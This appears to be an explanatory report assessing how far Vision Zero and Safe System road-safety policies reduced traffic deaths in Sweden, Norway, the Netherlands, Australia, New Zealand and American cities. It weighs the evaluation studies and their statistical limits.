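By 2016 the government thought progress had stalled since 2010, and it relaunched Vision Zero with more attention to pedestrians and cyclists. Traffic speeds had not improved since 2012, and the number of speeding fines from manual police checks fell sharply between 2011 and 2016.

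### Which measures explain the decline

Johan Strandroth, a researcher at Trafikverket and Chalmers University of Technology, tried to explain the fall in deaths by analysing individual crashes. He began with the 332 car occupants killed in 2000 and estimated which would have survived with the safety measures Sweden had introduced by 2010. If both stability control and a median barrier might have prevented a death, he counted it as one prevented death.

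Strandroth estimated that the measures would have prevented 135 of the 332 deaths (41%), leaving 197. Deaths actually fell by 53%, to 156 in 2010. Known measures therefore explain 135 of the 176 fewer deaths, about 77% of the fall. The other 41 could reflect the recession, chance or changes the method did not include, and Strandroth says future work needs to account for outside factors and random variation. Traffic grew over the decade, so the measures and other influences together must have had a larger effect than the fall in deaths suggests.

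In his thesis, *Identifying the Potential of Combined Road Safety Interventions* (2015), Strandroth estimates that head-on and single-vehicle crashes fell most, and attributes this largely to median barriers and electronic stability control. His method predicted a mix of crash types for 2010 that was very similar to the real one. This is good evidence for the effect of barriers and stability control, since a recession or a general change in attitudes would not be expected to reduce head-on and single-vehicle crashes so much more than others.

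The method has done less well at prediction. In *A New Method to Evaluate Future Impact of Vehicle Safety Technology*, Strandroth forecast that car-occupant deaths would fall by 53% between 2010 and 2020, but the forum's figures show a fall of 30%, from 151 to 106. The method underestimated the fall in the first decade and overestimated it in the second. Both errors would be expected if temporary influences made deaths unusually low in 2010. The new technology may also have spread more slowly, or worked less well, than Strandroth assumed.

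The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Compliance with speed limits barely changed, so it cannot explain much of the fall in deaths, although Sweden did lower some limits. Seat-belt use among drivers rose from 90% in 2000 to 98% in 2014, partly because of reminders built into cars. Even a small increase matters, because the 2.4% of drivers who were unbelted in 2020 made up 32% of the car drivers killed.

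Barriers and cars alone can't easily explain the fall in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Between 2000 and 2020, deaths fell by 73% among car occupants, 66% among pedestrians, 62% among cyclists and only 23% among motorcyclists. Median barriers don't protect people crossing a street, so slower urban traffic, better car fronts or other changes must also have saved many lives.

### How much credit Vision Zero deserves

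Road deaths in Sweden fell by about half within roughly 15 years of the country adopting Vision Zero, or by somewhat less after allowing for changes in counting. This proves that a country can greatly reduce deaths while people drive more. But the figures would look the same if safer cars and a recession had caused most of the fall. Trafikverket's *Effects of Vision Zero* is more cautious than many admirers of the policy. It credits Vision Zero with greater cooperation and management by objectives, but gives no estimate of lives saved.

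Since 1997, Sweden's road deaths have fallen about as fast as the EU's, and their long-run rate of decline is about the same as before. This is strong evidence against the claim that Vision Zero transformed the trend, but only weak evidence that the policy did nothing, because the earlier decline might have slowed without new measures and other countries were adopting similar ones.

A rough estimate from individual measures falls between the two accounts. Trafikverket credits the barrier programme with preventing about 50 deaths a year, and the new speed limits prevented between about 6 and 17, depending on whether the estimate uses speed models or the measured fall in deaths. Without these two measures, Sweden might have had about 260 to 270 deaths in 2025 instead of 203, so they would account for roughly a fifth of the fall since 1997. This figure leaves out cameras and any Swedish influence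 on car design. It could also be too high, because stability control now prevents some of the crashes that barriers used to catch, and a government guided by cost–benefit analysis would probably have built many of the barriers anyway.

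## Judging the records of Norway and the Netherlands

It is unclear how much Vision Zero contributed to the fall in Sweden's road deaths, because safer cars and recessions could have produced much of it. Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands have tried to separate the effect of policy from other causes by estimating what individual measures prevented or by testing whether casualties fell faster when policy was stronger. Norway's road deaths also fell much faster after it adopted Vision Zero in 2001 than before, a change that is not clear in Sweden's figures.

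### Norwegian deaths before and after 2001

Norway's road deaths peaked at 560 in 1970 and fell by an average of 2.1% a year until 2000. The table shows multi-year averages because the yearly count is small and fluctuates.

| Period | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 306 |
| 1998–2001 | 318 |
| 2008–2011 | 211 |
| 2018–2021 | 97 |

From 1998–2001 to 2018–2021, road deaths in Norway fell by 5.8% a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the country would have had about 208 deaths a year at the end of that period instead of 97. The decline was faster in the second decade (7.5% a year) than in the first (4.0%), while Sweden's progress slowed after 2010. Safer cars reached both countries, so they cannot easily explain the difference between them.

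The choice of years makes Norway's record look somewhat better. Norway had a bad year in 2000, with 341 road deaths, and the government was under pressure to act after a ferry accident and a train crash had killed 35 people within a few months. Some improvement was likely after such a year, although the 1998–2001 average was only slightly above that of the 1990s. *Innovation and long-term planning in public policy* (Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues, 2023) also calls the numbers for 2020 and 2021 abnormally low, perhaps partly because of the pandemic.

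Norwegian traffic grew by 42% between 2000 and 2019, according to the International Transport Forum (ITF), so less driving does not explain the long fall. But the risk on the roads had been falling for decades before Vision Zero. *Risk of road traffic injury in Norway 1970–2022* (2024) finds that the risk of death or injury fell by more than 70% for most groups of road users over that period. Its possible explanations include better medical care, which saves crash victims without making the roads safer.

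### What explains the fall from 2000 to 2019

Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, fitted trend lines to the casualty figures. Deaths fell by 68.6%, serious injuries by 50.5%, and the two combined by 54.1%. They then tried to explain the combined fall one factor at a time.

For each factor and each year, they estimated how many more people would have died or been seriously injured without it. In 2010, for example, the trend line gives 982 such casualties, and they estimate that there would have been 1,059 without the road improvements made since 2000. Casualties were therefore 92.7% of what they would have been without the improvements (982 / 1,059 = 0.927).

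Elvik and Høye combined the factors by multiplying the shares of casualties that would remain under each one, as in Elvik's estimate of full compliance. They also tried two versions that allow for more overlap between factors. If three factors, each acting alone, would leave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of casualties, the three versions give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Share of casualties left | Combined reduction |
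|---|---|---|
| The factors work independently | 0.504 | 49.6% |
| The strongest factor weakens the others | 0.504 to the power 0.7 | 38.1% |
| The two strongest factors weaken the others | 0.504 to the power 0.56 | 31.9% |

The main breakdown uses the middle version and attributes 59% of the decline in deaths and serious injuries to the factors studied. The combined total fell by about 54% between 2000 and 2019, and the factors account for roughly 32 of those 54 percentage points. The 59% should not be applied to the 68.6% fall in deaths, because serious injuries far outnumber deaths in the combined total.

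Lower average speed made the largest contribution, followed by road improvements and safer cars, but no single factor dominated. Seat belts, cycle helmets and speed cameras also helped. Some of these effects are well established. When Norway rebuilt the E6 in Østfold as a motorway, deaths and serious injuries there fell by about 75%. In 2001, Norway lowered the speed limit by 10 km/h on 1,134 km of its more dangerous rural roads, which saved an estimated nine lives a year.

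Studies from 1991 and 2019 indicate that the police now record a smaller share of serious injuries than they used to, which accounts for part of the fall in recorded injuries. But safety did improve, since deaths, which Elvik and Høye assume are always reported, fell even more than recorded injuries.

Elvik and Høye think they have probably underestimated what safety measures achieved, because they lacked the data to include municipal roads, wider use of 30 km/h zones, drink-driving, driver training or faster ambulances. An underestimate is plausible, but the unexplained 41% could also include changes that had nothing to do with policy. They describe their estimates as educated guesses at best, because nobody can rerun history with one factor removed.

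The leading role of speed also makes it harder to judge how much credit Vision Zero deserves. The share of Norwegian vehicles within the speed limit rose from 45.6% in 2006 to 62.1% in 2019, while compliance in Sweden barely changed. The Safe System approach calls for slower traffic, but cameras, higher fines and ordinary policing may have produced much of the slowdown, and a government without Vision Zero could have used all of them.

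### Testing the Safe System approach as a whole

Adding up measures cannot show whether the policy behind them mattered. Elvik and Nævestad (2023) tried to test the approach itself in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*. The International Transport Forum's criteria were too abstract to count, so they first wrote simpler definitions.

Nævestad and colleagues list criteria of this kind for road safety management:

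- The government has set a numerical target for reducing deaths or serious injuries.
- It continuously tracks a set of safety performance indicators.
- Its action plan specifies the measures for a given period and who must carry out each one.
- Someone checks whether the measures have been carried out.

A researcher can look up each of these elements in official documents and turn it into a yearly variable. The variable can be 0 or 1 for an element that is either absent or present, and can rise over time for one that grows gradually.

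Elvik and Nævestad related such elements to the yearly number of people killed or seriously injured, using negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts. In its general form, the model is

expected casualties = e^(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each x is one of the variables and each b is a coefficient that the computer estimates from the data. A negative coefficient means that casualties were lower when the element was present or stronger. If the coefficient for having a numerical target were −0.10, for instance, the model would predict about 10% fewer casualties in years with a target than in otherwise similar years without one, because e^−0.10 is about 0.90.

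The simplest model for counts assumes that they vary only by chance. Real totals vary more than that because weather and the economy also change. The negative binomial model allows for this extra variation. Analysts who ignored it would too easily mistake an ordinary good year for an effect of policy.

The results were broadly consistent with what the theory predicts. Elvik and Nævestad conclude that road safety in Norway very probably improved more with the Safe System approach than it otherwise would have. They do not claim to have proved this, but say a causal interpretation would become plausible, though still open to dispute, if researchers found the same patterns in other data.

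Their caution is justified. Norway introduced the elements of the approach gradually, while cars and hospitals were also improving, so a regression has little information to separate the effects of these changes. We also can't observe how Norway would have done without Vision Zero. A model of a single country can't support "very probably" by itself, but separate evidence that motorways, barriers and lower speeds work makes the claim more believable.

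### An index of how much policy there was

In *The development of a road safety policy index and its application*, Elvik (2024) combined statistics on the use of ten road safety measures into one number for each year from 1980 to 2021. The index started at 50 and reached 185. Because it treats policy as a matter of degree, it can distinguish a government that adopted a vision but did little from one that built and enforced a great deal.

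He chose the ten measures because data on them existed, so the index leaves out any part of the policy that was not recorded. Nævestad and colleagues note that Norway has surprisingly poor historical statistics on which safety measures it took, when, and on what scale.

Elvik fitted regression models for deaths, for deaths and serious injuries, and for all injuries. The coefficient for the index was negative, so stronger policy was associated with fewer casualties. He considers the direction of the relationship almost beyond doubt but is less certain of its size. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate the effect from such models, and they do not always give the same result.

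A small difference in the assumed effect of each index point can change the answer considerably. In an invented example, if each point lowers expected deaths by about 0.4%, a rise from 50 to 185 implies 42% fewer deaths than if policy had stayed at its 1980 level. If the effect is about 0.6%, the same rise implies 56% fewer. Forty-two years of data from one country may not be enough to choose between two such values, because the index and many other influences on safety rose together.

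The models also included one variable for Norway's adoption of Vision Zero and another for having a numerical target. Both had effects beyond that of the index. This could mean that a vision and a target make agencies work better in ways that the ten measures do not capture. But the Vision Zero variable changes only once, around 2001, so its effect also reflects anything else that changed at about that time and is weak evidence for Vision Zero in particular.

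### Scoring Norway's four-year plans

Norway has had a national action plan for road safety every four years since 2002. Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues studied the first five plans to see whether they had improved, and whether better plans were associated with larger reductions in casualties. They scored each plan on 22 items, such as whether it had a numerical target, whether it linked measures to an analysis of problems, and whether each measure had a responsible body.

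Most items were worth no more than one point, but two were worth as many points as the plan had performance indicators. The table separates those points from the rest of the score.

| Plan | Total score | Points from counting indicators | Other points | Measures with proven effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | 19.9 | 16 | 3.9 | 14.7% |
| 2006–2009 | 25.7 | 20 | 5.7 | 9.2% |
| 2010–2013 | 33.9 | 24 | 9.9 | 11.2% |
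| 2014–2017 | 31.9 | 20 | 11.9 | 3.3% |
| 2018–2021 | 45.0 | 26 | 19.0 | 5.1% |

More than half of every total comes from counting indicators. Without those points, the score still rises with every plan, which supports the finding that the plans improved. The first two plans had no numerical casualty target because Norwegian politicians did not support one. The number of bodies that signed the plan rose from three to six, and by 2018 nearly every measure had one clearly responsible body.

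Plans with higher scores tended to go with larger percentage falls in deaths and serious injuries, but the comparison has only six data points, one of them from before the first plan. A curve fitted these points better than a straight line, but Elvik and colleagues rejected it because, if extended, it implied that a sufficiently good plan would increase casualties. They say nobody should read the relationship as cause and effect.

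More ambitious targets were not associated with faster progress. After Norway introduced a numerical target, it aimed to reduce casualties by 4.6% to 5.5% a year, but they fell faster than the target in only the first three years. Across all 20 years, casualties fell slightly more slowly when targets were more ambitious. This correlation was so weak (−0.12) that it is better read as no relationship than as evidence that ambitious targets do harm, but it does not support earlier studies in which such targets seemed to help.

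The last column of the table shows that only a small share of the measures in each plan had a proven effect on deaths and serious injuries, and that this share fell over time. Nobody knows the effect of most of the other measures. Elvik and colleagues suggest that a more systematic approach, rather than a larger share of proven measures, may explain Norway's progress.

The percentages give little support to that suggestion because they count every measure equally. The 136 measures in the 2018–2021 plan included building about 192 km of four-lane motorway and having the police consider a certain kind of conversation with repeat offenders. A few large projects could account for most of the lives a plan saves, even if only a very small share of its measures were proven.

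### Norway since 2020

The four-year average number of people killed or seriously injured in Norway fell continuously for 22 years, twice as long as the longest earlier decline. It rose slightly in 2023. Since the averages for 2019–2022 and 2020–2023 share three years, the rise means that more people were killed or seriously injured in 2023 than in 2019.

Norway therefore had little chance of meeting its target of at most 500 deaths and serious injuries in 2024. There had been 673 in 2019, so the number would have had to fall by at least a quarter in a single year. The target for 2030 is 350.

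Part of the explanation may be that the easiest reductions come first. When Elvik plotted his policy index against casualties, the curve flattened, so each further reduction took more policy than the last. But Norway has not run out of effective measures. By the end of 2018 it had built 340 km of the 1,340 km of 2+1 road that it considered suitable. Nævestad and colleagues mention public scepticism about restrictive measures, a shortage of resources in the traffic police and a maintenance backlog on county roads. In a 2024 comparison they cite, Norway still had the lowest road death rate in Europe, for the ninth year running.

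*Safe System maturity and Safe System readiness* (Nævestad, Sam and colleagues, 2026) found the same obstacles more recently. It compared Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands with Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia, using official documents and focus groups with 117 people in total. Participants in the African countries spoke of too little money, corruption and weak institutions. Those in the European countries generally said they knew what was needed, but that politicians felt no urgency and people valued the freedom to take risks. Several very effective measures remain unused in the European countries, partly by government choice.

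### The Dutch evaluation of 1998–2007

In the main evaluation of Sustainable Safety, published by SWOV in 2009, Weijermars and van Schagen examined why road deaths in the Netherlands fell between 1998 and 2007. According to Elvik and colleagues, the report concluded that better infrastructure made an important contribution, but did not test whether deaths fell faster after the programme began than before. It therefore does not show whether the pace of decline changed in the Netherlands as it did in Norway.

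People usually cite the evaluation as finding about 30% fewer deaths and benefits about four times the costs. The 30% is probably relative to the number of deaths expected without the measures, not the number in 1998. A benefit–cost ratio requires an estimate of how many deaths the measures prevented, which the change since 1998 does not provide.

The number of lives saved by a 30% reduction in deaths depends considerably on the baseline. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths in the first year, and safer cars and other trends would have reduced that to 900 without the programme. If the programme prevents 30% of those 900 deaths, it saves 270 lives a year and 630 deaths remain. If deaths are instead 30% below the first year's total, 700 remain and the programme has saved 200 lives a year.

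The four-to-one ratio of benefits to costs depends on the same estimate. If the programme had prevented 200 deaths instead of 270, and all the benefits shrank in proportion, the ratio would fall to about three. Even if it had prevented only half as many deaths as estimated, the benefits would still be about twice the costs. The economic case for the Dutch measures is therefore more robust than the exact percentage, though it does not extend to the vision behind them.

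### Why Dutch progress stalled

Sustainable Safety needed strong central direction. It depended on large investments, mainly in roads, and on decisions by many bodies that the national government did not control. Providing that direction became harder from 2000. Wegman and colleagues, whom Nævestad and colleagues cite, report that the planning structure for road transport changed, policy moved to lower levels of government and road safety became a lower political priority. They suggest that road safety may have lost priority partly because of its earlier success.

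The programme became less prominent and its effects less visible, although SWOV's principles remained in use, with new editions in 2005 and 2018. This decline began early in the period that the 2009 evaluation covers. A rebuilt junction keeps protecting people for decades, so a programme can slow down well before the casualty figures show it.

Cycling is the other main reason. Cyclists make up more than a third of the people killed on Dutch roads and more than two-thirds of those seriously injured. Wegman and Schepers (2024), also cited in the Norwegian review, analyse a persistent rise in bicycle crashes despite the Safe System approach. They find that the country falls short in dealing with the amount of cycling, the risk of crashing and the risk of injury, above all in crashes that involve no other road user.

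Separating bicycles from cars does not prevent these falls, which make up a growing share of bicycle crashes as collisions with cars become rarer. Wegman and Schepers think better road design could still make cycling considerably safer, but they are unsure whether the Netherlands can eliminate bicycle crashes by 2050.

### How few studies measure results

In late 2024, Nævestad and colleagues searched two scientific databases for research on Vision Zero, the Safe System approach and Sustainable Safety, and found 106 relevant studies. Fifty were case studies of how a country, city or organisation had put the ideas into practice, and 33 dealt with principles. Only seven examined what the policies had done, or could do, to reduce deaths and serious injuries, and in three of these it was a secondary theme.

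Even the seven are a mixed group. One is Elvik's forecast of what full compliance could achieve in Norway. Another evaluates a single measure, Swedish 2+1 roads. Others compare national death rates or describe how deaths fell in countries that had adopted Vision Zero, which can't separate the policy's effect from that of everything else that differed. Elvik and Nævestad's regression comes closest to testing a whole national policy.

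The search somewhat understates the evidence. It covered only scientific publications in English, so it would have missed the Dutch evaluation, which SWOV published in Dutch. It would also have missed the many studies of barriers, roundabouts and speed limits that never mention Vision Zero. Far more evidence shows that the individual measures work than shows that adopting the policy leads governments to use more of them.

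The Norwegian evidence also comes from a small group. Elvik is an author of the review and of every evaluation of Norway's overall policy described here. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, which leads work on the country's safety plans, paid for the review. Elvik and his colleagues are open about the weaknesses of their methods, but independent researchers have not yet replicated the results.

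The case studies in the review generally found that no country or city had fully implemented the approach. This makes the policy hard to refute, because supporters can credit it when deaths fall and blame incomplete implementation when they don't. A fair test would require researchers to record a country's level of implementation before they look at its casualty figures. Elvik and Nævestad's definitions make this possible.

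## Results in Australia, New Zealand and large cities

Australia, New Zealand and dozens of American cities adopted Vision Zero or the Safe System approach, and in many of these places road deaths later rose. Either the approach does not work there, or the authorities announced it but carried out little of it. Determining which explanation is right requires knowing what each government did, as well as the casualty figures.

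### Telling a declared policy from one carried out

Four things are worth checking:

- how much money the authority spent on changing roads, as opposed to publicity
- how many kilometres of dangerous road it rebuilt, as a share of what needed rebuilding
- how many speed limits it changed, and whether the new ones fit the crashes that can happen there
- whether it measures indicators such as traffic speed every year and publishes them

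Sweden does well on most of these, thanks to its barriers, new speed limits and yearly public review. The share of suitable road that has been converted matters more than the total length. Norway's 340 km of 2+1 road, for example, was only about a quarter of what it considered suitable.

The share rebuilt also limits what a policy can achieve:

fall in total deaths = share of deaths on treated streets × fall in deaths on those streets

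If 10% of a city's road deaths occur on the streets it rebuilds, and rebuilding prevents 40% of them, total deaths fall by 4%. In a city with 30 deaths a year, that is about six fewer deaths over five years. But chance alone will typically move the difference between the five-year totals before and after rebuilding by about 17 deaths. The measures could therefore work very well on every street they reach without producing a detectable change in the city's total.

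Interim targets make it easier to see whether officials are doing what they promised. In Streetsblog USA's *Is Your City Committed to Vision Zero or Just Paying Lip Service* (2017), Stacy Thompson of the Boston group LivableStreets Alliance blames slow progress partly on a lack of clear goals and benchmarks, which makes it hard to hold officials accountable.

### Australia

Australian governments adopted the Safe System approach in the 2000s. The current national strategy aims to halve annual road deaths from their 2018–2020 average, to about 570 by 2030. Deaths rose from about 1,100 in 2020 to about 1,300 in 2024, and stayed near that level in 2025. Traffic was light in 2020, but the recent totals are also well above the 2018–2020 average. To get from 1,300 to 570 in five years, deaths would have to fall by 15% a year, about twice as fast as they did in Sweden's best decade under Vision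 Zero.

Australia's default speed limits are well above what the principles allow. Tingvall and Haworth allowed at most 70 km/h where head-on crashes are possible and 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians. The default limit outside towns is 100 km/h in most of Australia, even on undivided roads, and the default in towns is 50 km/h.

Victoria should have had the best results, since Tingvall worked there and the name "Safe System" came from its road authority. The state aimed for fewer than 200 road deaths in 2020 and had just over 210, in a year of lockdowns, but it had almost 300 in 2023. Green and colleagues found that Victoria had only partly built the approach into its policies. In their 2026 comparison of European and African countries, Nævestad and colleagues cite this study among several showing insufficient implementation in rich countries. They also cite Muir and colleagues, who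 studied Victoria in 2018 and found that the obstacles were mostly social and political, and that governments' actions depended largely on what politicians thought the public would accept.

Australia's record is strong evidence that adopting the approach does not by itself reduce deaths. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of barriers and lower speed limits, because most of the country's rural roads still don't have them.

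### New Zealand

New Zealand's strategy, Road to Zero, began in 2020. It aimed to cut deaths and serious injuries by 40% from 2018 levels by 2030, mainly through median barriers, lower speed limits and more enforcement. There were 378 deaths in 2018, so a 40% cut in deaths would leave about 227 a year. Deaths fell to just under 320 in 2020 and 2021, rose to about 375 in 2022 and fell again to about 340 in 2023.

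A government led by the National Party took office in New Zealand in November 2023. It abandoned the Road to Zero strategy, put more emphasis on policing drink- and drug-driving, and ordered road authorities to reverse many of the lower speed limits. Road deaths fell to about 290 in 2024.

The timing does not support that reading. The rule on speed limits came into force only in late October 2024 and gave authorities until July 2025 to comply, so most of the lower limits were still in place when deaths fell, as were the barriers built under the old strategy. New Zealand was also in a recession in 2024, which tends to reduce road deaths. The drop of about 50 deaths is twice the typical chance difference between two such years, but a single year can't establish a trend.

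Any harm from the higher limits would also be hard to see at first. Suppose 10% of the country's deaths, about 29 a year, occur on roads where the limit goes back up, and average speed there rises by 3 km/h. The exponential model from the research on speed predicts 27% more deaths on those roads, or about eight more a year. Chance typically moves the national total by about 17, so the increase would take many years to show up in that total. Comparing the affected roads with similar roads whose limits stayed the same would reveal any effect sooner.

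### How much American cities put into practice

Evenson, LaJeunesse and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed-methods approach to describing Vision Zero initiatives in United States' municipalities*, searched the websites of all 788 American municipalities with at least 50,000 people. They found Vision Zero initiatives in 86 of them (10.9%). The share was 21.7% among municipalities with at least 100,000 people and 3.8% among smaller ones.

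| What the 86 initiatives had | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A target year for zero deaths | 51 | 59% |
| Evidence of measures carried out | 47 | 55% |
| A published plan | 39 | 45% |
| Documented progress towards their goals | 20 | 23% |
| A system for regularly tracking their actions | 4 | 5% |

More than half of the initiatives had promised zero deaths by a certain year, but only four had a system for checking whether they were doing the work. By 2020, 21 had paused or ended, and seven of those were active again in 2022. Cities may not publicise all their work on their websites, so the true figures are probably somewhat better. But the researchers also interviewed coordinators in 12 cities, and one said that public works staff mostly saw Vision Zero as "just another added project".

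Another coordinator said it was difficult to choose a target date. The city had settled on 2040, hoping that an ambitious deadline would force rapid change, but worried that any deaths that year would undercut the programme's credibility. Several cities chose much earlier dates: 2020 in Fremont, California; 2024 in Washington; and 2025 in Los Angeles, Austin and Portland.

### New York

Supporters of Vision Zero cite New York more than any other American city. It adopted the policy in 2014, when more than 250 people a year were dying in traffic. It then lowered its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph, installed speed cameras and redesigned streets and junctions. NYC DOT's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026) reports 205 deaths in 2025, down from 253 in 2024 and the fewest since the city began counting in 1910. The previous low was 206, in 2018, and deaths took seven years to fall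 back to that level. By 11 October 2026 the police had counted 151 deaths, compared with 155 in the same period of 2025, according to SparkyData's *New York's road deaths have fallen for a generation* (2026).

The improvement also began long before Vision Zero. SparkyData uses federal figures to compare yearly deaths in the late 1990s and the early 2020s.

| Road users killed | Late 1990s | Early 2020s |
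|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 206 | 105 |
| People in cars, vans, trucks and buses | 158 | 60 |
| People on motorcycles, mopeds and bicycles | about 51 | 71 |
| All | about 415 | about 240 |

*Examining a Lost Decade for Traffic Safety in Large US Cities* (Schneider, Barbee and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York averaged 275 traffic deaths a year in 2008–2012 and 227 in 2018–2022. Deaths fell by about 3% a year before Vision Zero and by about 2% a year in the decade that included it. New York's record looks better when compared with other large cities than with its own earlier trend. Its deaths per resident fell by 23.5% over that decade, while the rate for the 100 largest American cities taken together rose by a third.

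The progress did not extend to people on two wheels. Deaths on e-bikes, e-scooters and mopeds never exceeded five a year before 2020, but there were 66 in 2023 and 38 in 2025. Nobody counts how many people ride each kind of vehicle, so it is unclear whether riding became more dangerous or just more common. The journalist Elizabeth Kim (2026) reported in *Blood on the streets* that at least 18 cyclists had been killed by late August 2026, compared with 10 in the same period of 2025. The increase is worrying, but with numbers this small it could be due to chance.

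### What the controlled studies of New York found

A comparison group helps separate the policy's effect from wider trends. Dragan's *Major Traffic Safety Reform and Road Traffic Injuries* compares New York City residents on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, with Medicaid patients in nearby counties that had not adopted the reforms, using data from 2009 to 2021. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without the policy the city would have followed the same percentage trend as the counties.

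Dragan estimated that Vision Zero reduced traffic injuries in this group by 25%, or 77.5 a year per 100,000 people. Hospital stays fell by about 20% and brain injuries by about 30%. The comparison rules out causes that affected the city and its suburbs equally, such as safer cars, but not changes particular to the city. Dragan points out that the public bicycle scheme Citi Bike and the ride-hailing companies arrived at about the same time as Vision Zero.

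The effect disappeared during the pandemic. The redesigned junctions were still there in 2020, so either much of the earlier benefit came from something less permanent or the pandemic affected the city and its suburbs differently. Dragan suggests that a drop in police ticketing may be responsible.

In another comparison, *Vision Zero and Traffic Injury Prevention in New York City* found 36% fewer casualties on streets where the speed limit fell. This probably overstates the effect of the lower limit. Wales had about 19% fewer collisions than expected after a 10 mph cut, while New York's default limit fell by only 5 mph. Under the speed model's exponent of 3.9 for injury crashes, traffic would have to slow by about 11% to produce a 36% reduction, but Swedish drivers slowed by only about a third of the change in the posted limit. Other measures on the same streets may account for part of the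 reduction.

New York also made more thorough street safety improvements in some areas than in others. *Effects of a vision zero approach in New York City* (Shi, Atkinson-Palombo and Garrick, 2022) divided 2,115 census tracts into four groups by the density of residents and jobs, and compared 2004–2008 with 2014–2018. Pedestrian deaths fell by 18% across the city but rose by 6% in the least dense areas, where the city had installed the fewest improved crossings and other treatments. Pedestrians there were 16 times as likely to be killed as in the densest areas.

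One would expect this pattern if the treatments work and the city put too few of them where people were dying. But the least dense areas also have different streets and more driving, so the pattern doesn't prove that a lack of treatments was the reason.

New York City dropped a redesign of Third Avenue in Brooklyn after businesses complained, and weakened another on McGuinness Boulevard, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Serious Traffic Injuries Went Up This Summer Under Adams, Bucking a Trend* (2025). Campaigners counted 29 serious injuries since 2022 on the stretch of Third Avenue covered by the dropped plan. The transport department called their analysis arbitrary and inaccurate.

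New York City's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani's ten-year plan, restarts the McGuinness Boulevard project and lowers the speed limit to 15 mph at as many as 2,300 school locations. The city has also promised to improve visibility at 1,000 intersections a year, mostly by using physical objects to keep parked cars away from the corners (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Unveils Vision Zero Reimagined to Make Streets Safer*, 2026). New York has roughly 40,000 intersections, so ten years at that pace would cover about a quarter of them.

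### San Francisco, Boston and other early adopters

San Francisco pledged in 2014 to eliminate road deaths by 2024. It averaged 33 deaths a year in 2008–2012 and 35 in 2018–2022, and in 2024 it had more than 40. Boston, which aims to eliminate road deaths by 2030, had 107 in total in 2008–2012 and 106 in 2018–2022. Both cities grew, so deaths per resident fell by 3% in San Francisco and 9% in Boston, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

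Yearly traffic deaths rose from 247 to 310 in Los Angeles and from 28 to 53 in Portland. Fremont, which had aimed to reach zero in 2020, averaged 11 deaths a year in 2018–2022, up from eight.

*U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (Ferenchak, 2023) used data from 2007 to 2019 to compare fatal crashes before and after the pledge in 18 cities that had made a Vision Zero pledge by 2016. Fatal crashes fell in three cities, but the fall was statistically significant only in New York and Chicago, and Chicago's rate had been increasing for the last four years of the study. Fatal crashes rose in the other 15 cities, significantly in five.

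The pattern was more hopeful in seven cities, where the death rate rose after the pledge but began to fall in 2017 or 2018. Ferenchak suggests that the policies may take several years to work. National deaths also began to fall at about that time, though less steeply than in most of these cities.

Results were worse in cities where more people commuted by driving alone, and better in dense cities with more walking and public transport. Ferenchak also counted words in the cities' action plans, assuming that cities write more about what they intend to do. Cities whose plans mentioned pedestrians and technology more often tended to have better results for pedestrians, while those whose plans mentioned enforcement more often tended to have worse ones. This is very weak evidence about enforcement, because a city can write about a measure without carrying it out, and a city with a worsening problem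 may write about it more.

### Comparing adopters with other cities

Road deaths were rising in most of the United States, so a before-and-after comparison alone is unfair to American cities that adopted Vision Zero. Schneider and colleagues compared 17 early adopters with the other 83 of the 100 largest cities. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, road deaths per resident rose by 15% in the adopting cities and by 40% in the others, a statistically significant difference.

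New York accounts for much of it, because it had about a third of the adopters' residents and by far their largest fall in deaths. Thirteen of the other adopters, including Los Angeles, Chicago and Philadelphia, together had about 25% more deaths per resident than before, which is still better than 40% but much worse than 15%.

The adopting cities also tended to be denser and richer, and such cities have fewer road deaths whatever their policy. When the researchers allowed for density, income and the number of people who commute by car, the death rate rose by 1.99 per 100,000 people in the adopting cities and by 3.21 in the others. The gap of 1.22 was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time if adoption made no difference.

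The study's p-value of 0.11 implies a plausible range from about 2.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people in the adopting cities to about 0.3 more. The central estimate would mean 12 fewer deaths a year in a city of one million, which would be a major success. The result is compatible with that and with no benefit, so it does not prove that Vision Zero had no effect.

### Failed programmes or unbuilt ones

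*Vision Zero and Complete Streets*, a policy brief from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, examines whether these programmes have reduced deaths and stresses their drawbacks. It regards the slower traffic caused by speed humps, narrower roads and lower limits as a major trade-off. It also criticises Complete Streets, a related design approach that makes room for walking, cycling and public transport, because its accompanying transit plans have done little to stop the decline in ridership. Most cities that promised zero deaths now have more deaths than before, as described above, so critics can argue that residents put up with slower journeys for no benefit.

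Supporters reply that most of these cities made little effort. The survey by Evenson and colleagues supports them, since it found evidence of any measures being carried out in only about half of the initiatives. This finding also weakens the complaint about slower journeys, because a city that rebuilt few streets can't have delayed many drivers.

The two explanations make different predictions, though not about the figure that gets the most attention.

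| Evidence | If the measures fail in American conditions | If cities built too little |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt streets compared with similar untouched ones | Little difference in deaths | Clearly fewer deaths on rebuilt streets |
| Cities that rebuilt a lot compared with cities that rebuilt little | Similar trends | Better trends where cities rebuilt more |
| Citywide deaths after a pledge | Little change | Little change |

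Evidence from individual streets mostly favours the supporters. Roundabouts, speed humps and narrower streets have reduced crashes in many places, including San Diego, where citywide deaths per resident still rose by 35%. Nobody has yet properly compared cities of similar density and income that had rebuilt different shares of their dangerous streets.

But if supporters are right that most cities that adopt Vision Zero do not carry it out, someone deciding whether to back a pledge should expect little from the pledge itself, and the money and the list of streets matter more.

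### Helsinki and Oslo

Oslo, with about 680,000 residents, had one road death in 2019, and no pedestrians or cyclists were killed. Helsinki, which is about the same size, had no road deaths in the 12 months to July 2025, compared with about 30 a year in the late 1980s.

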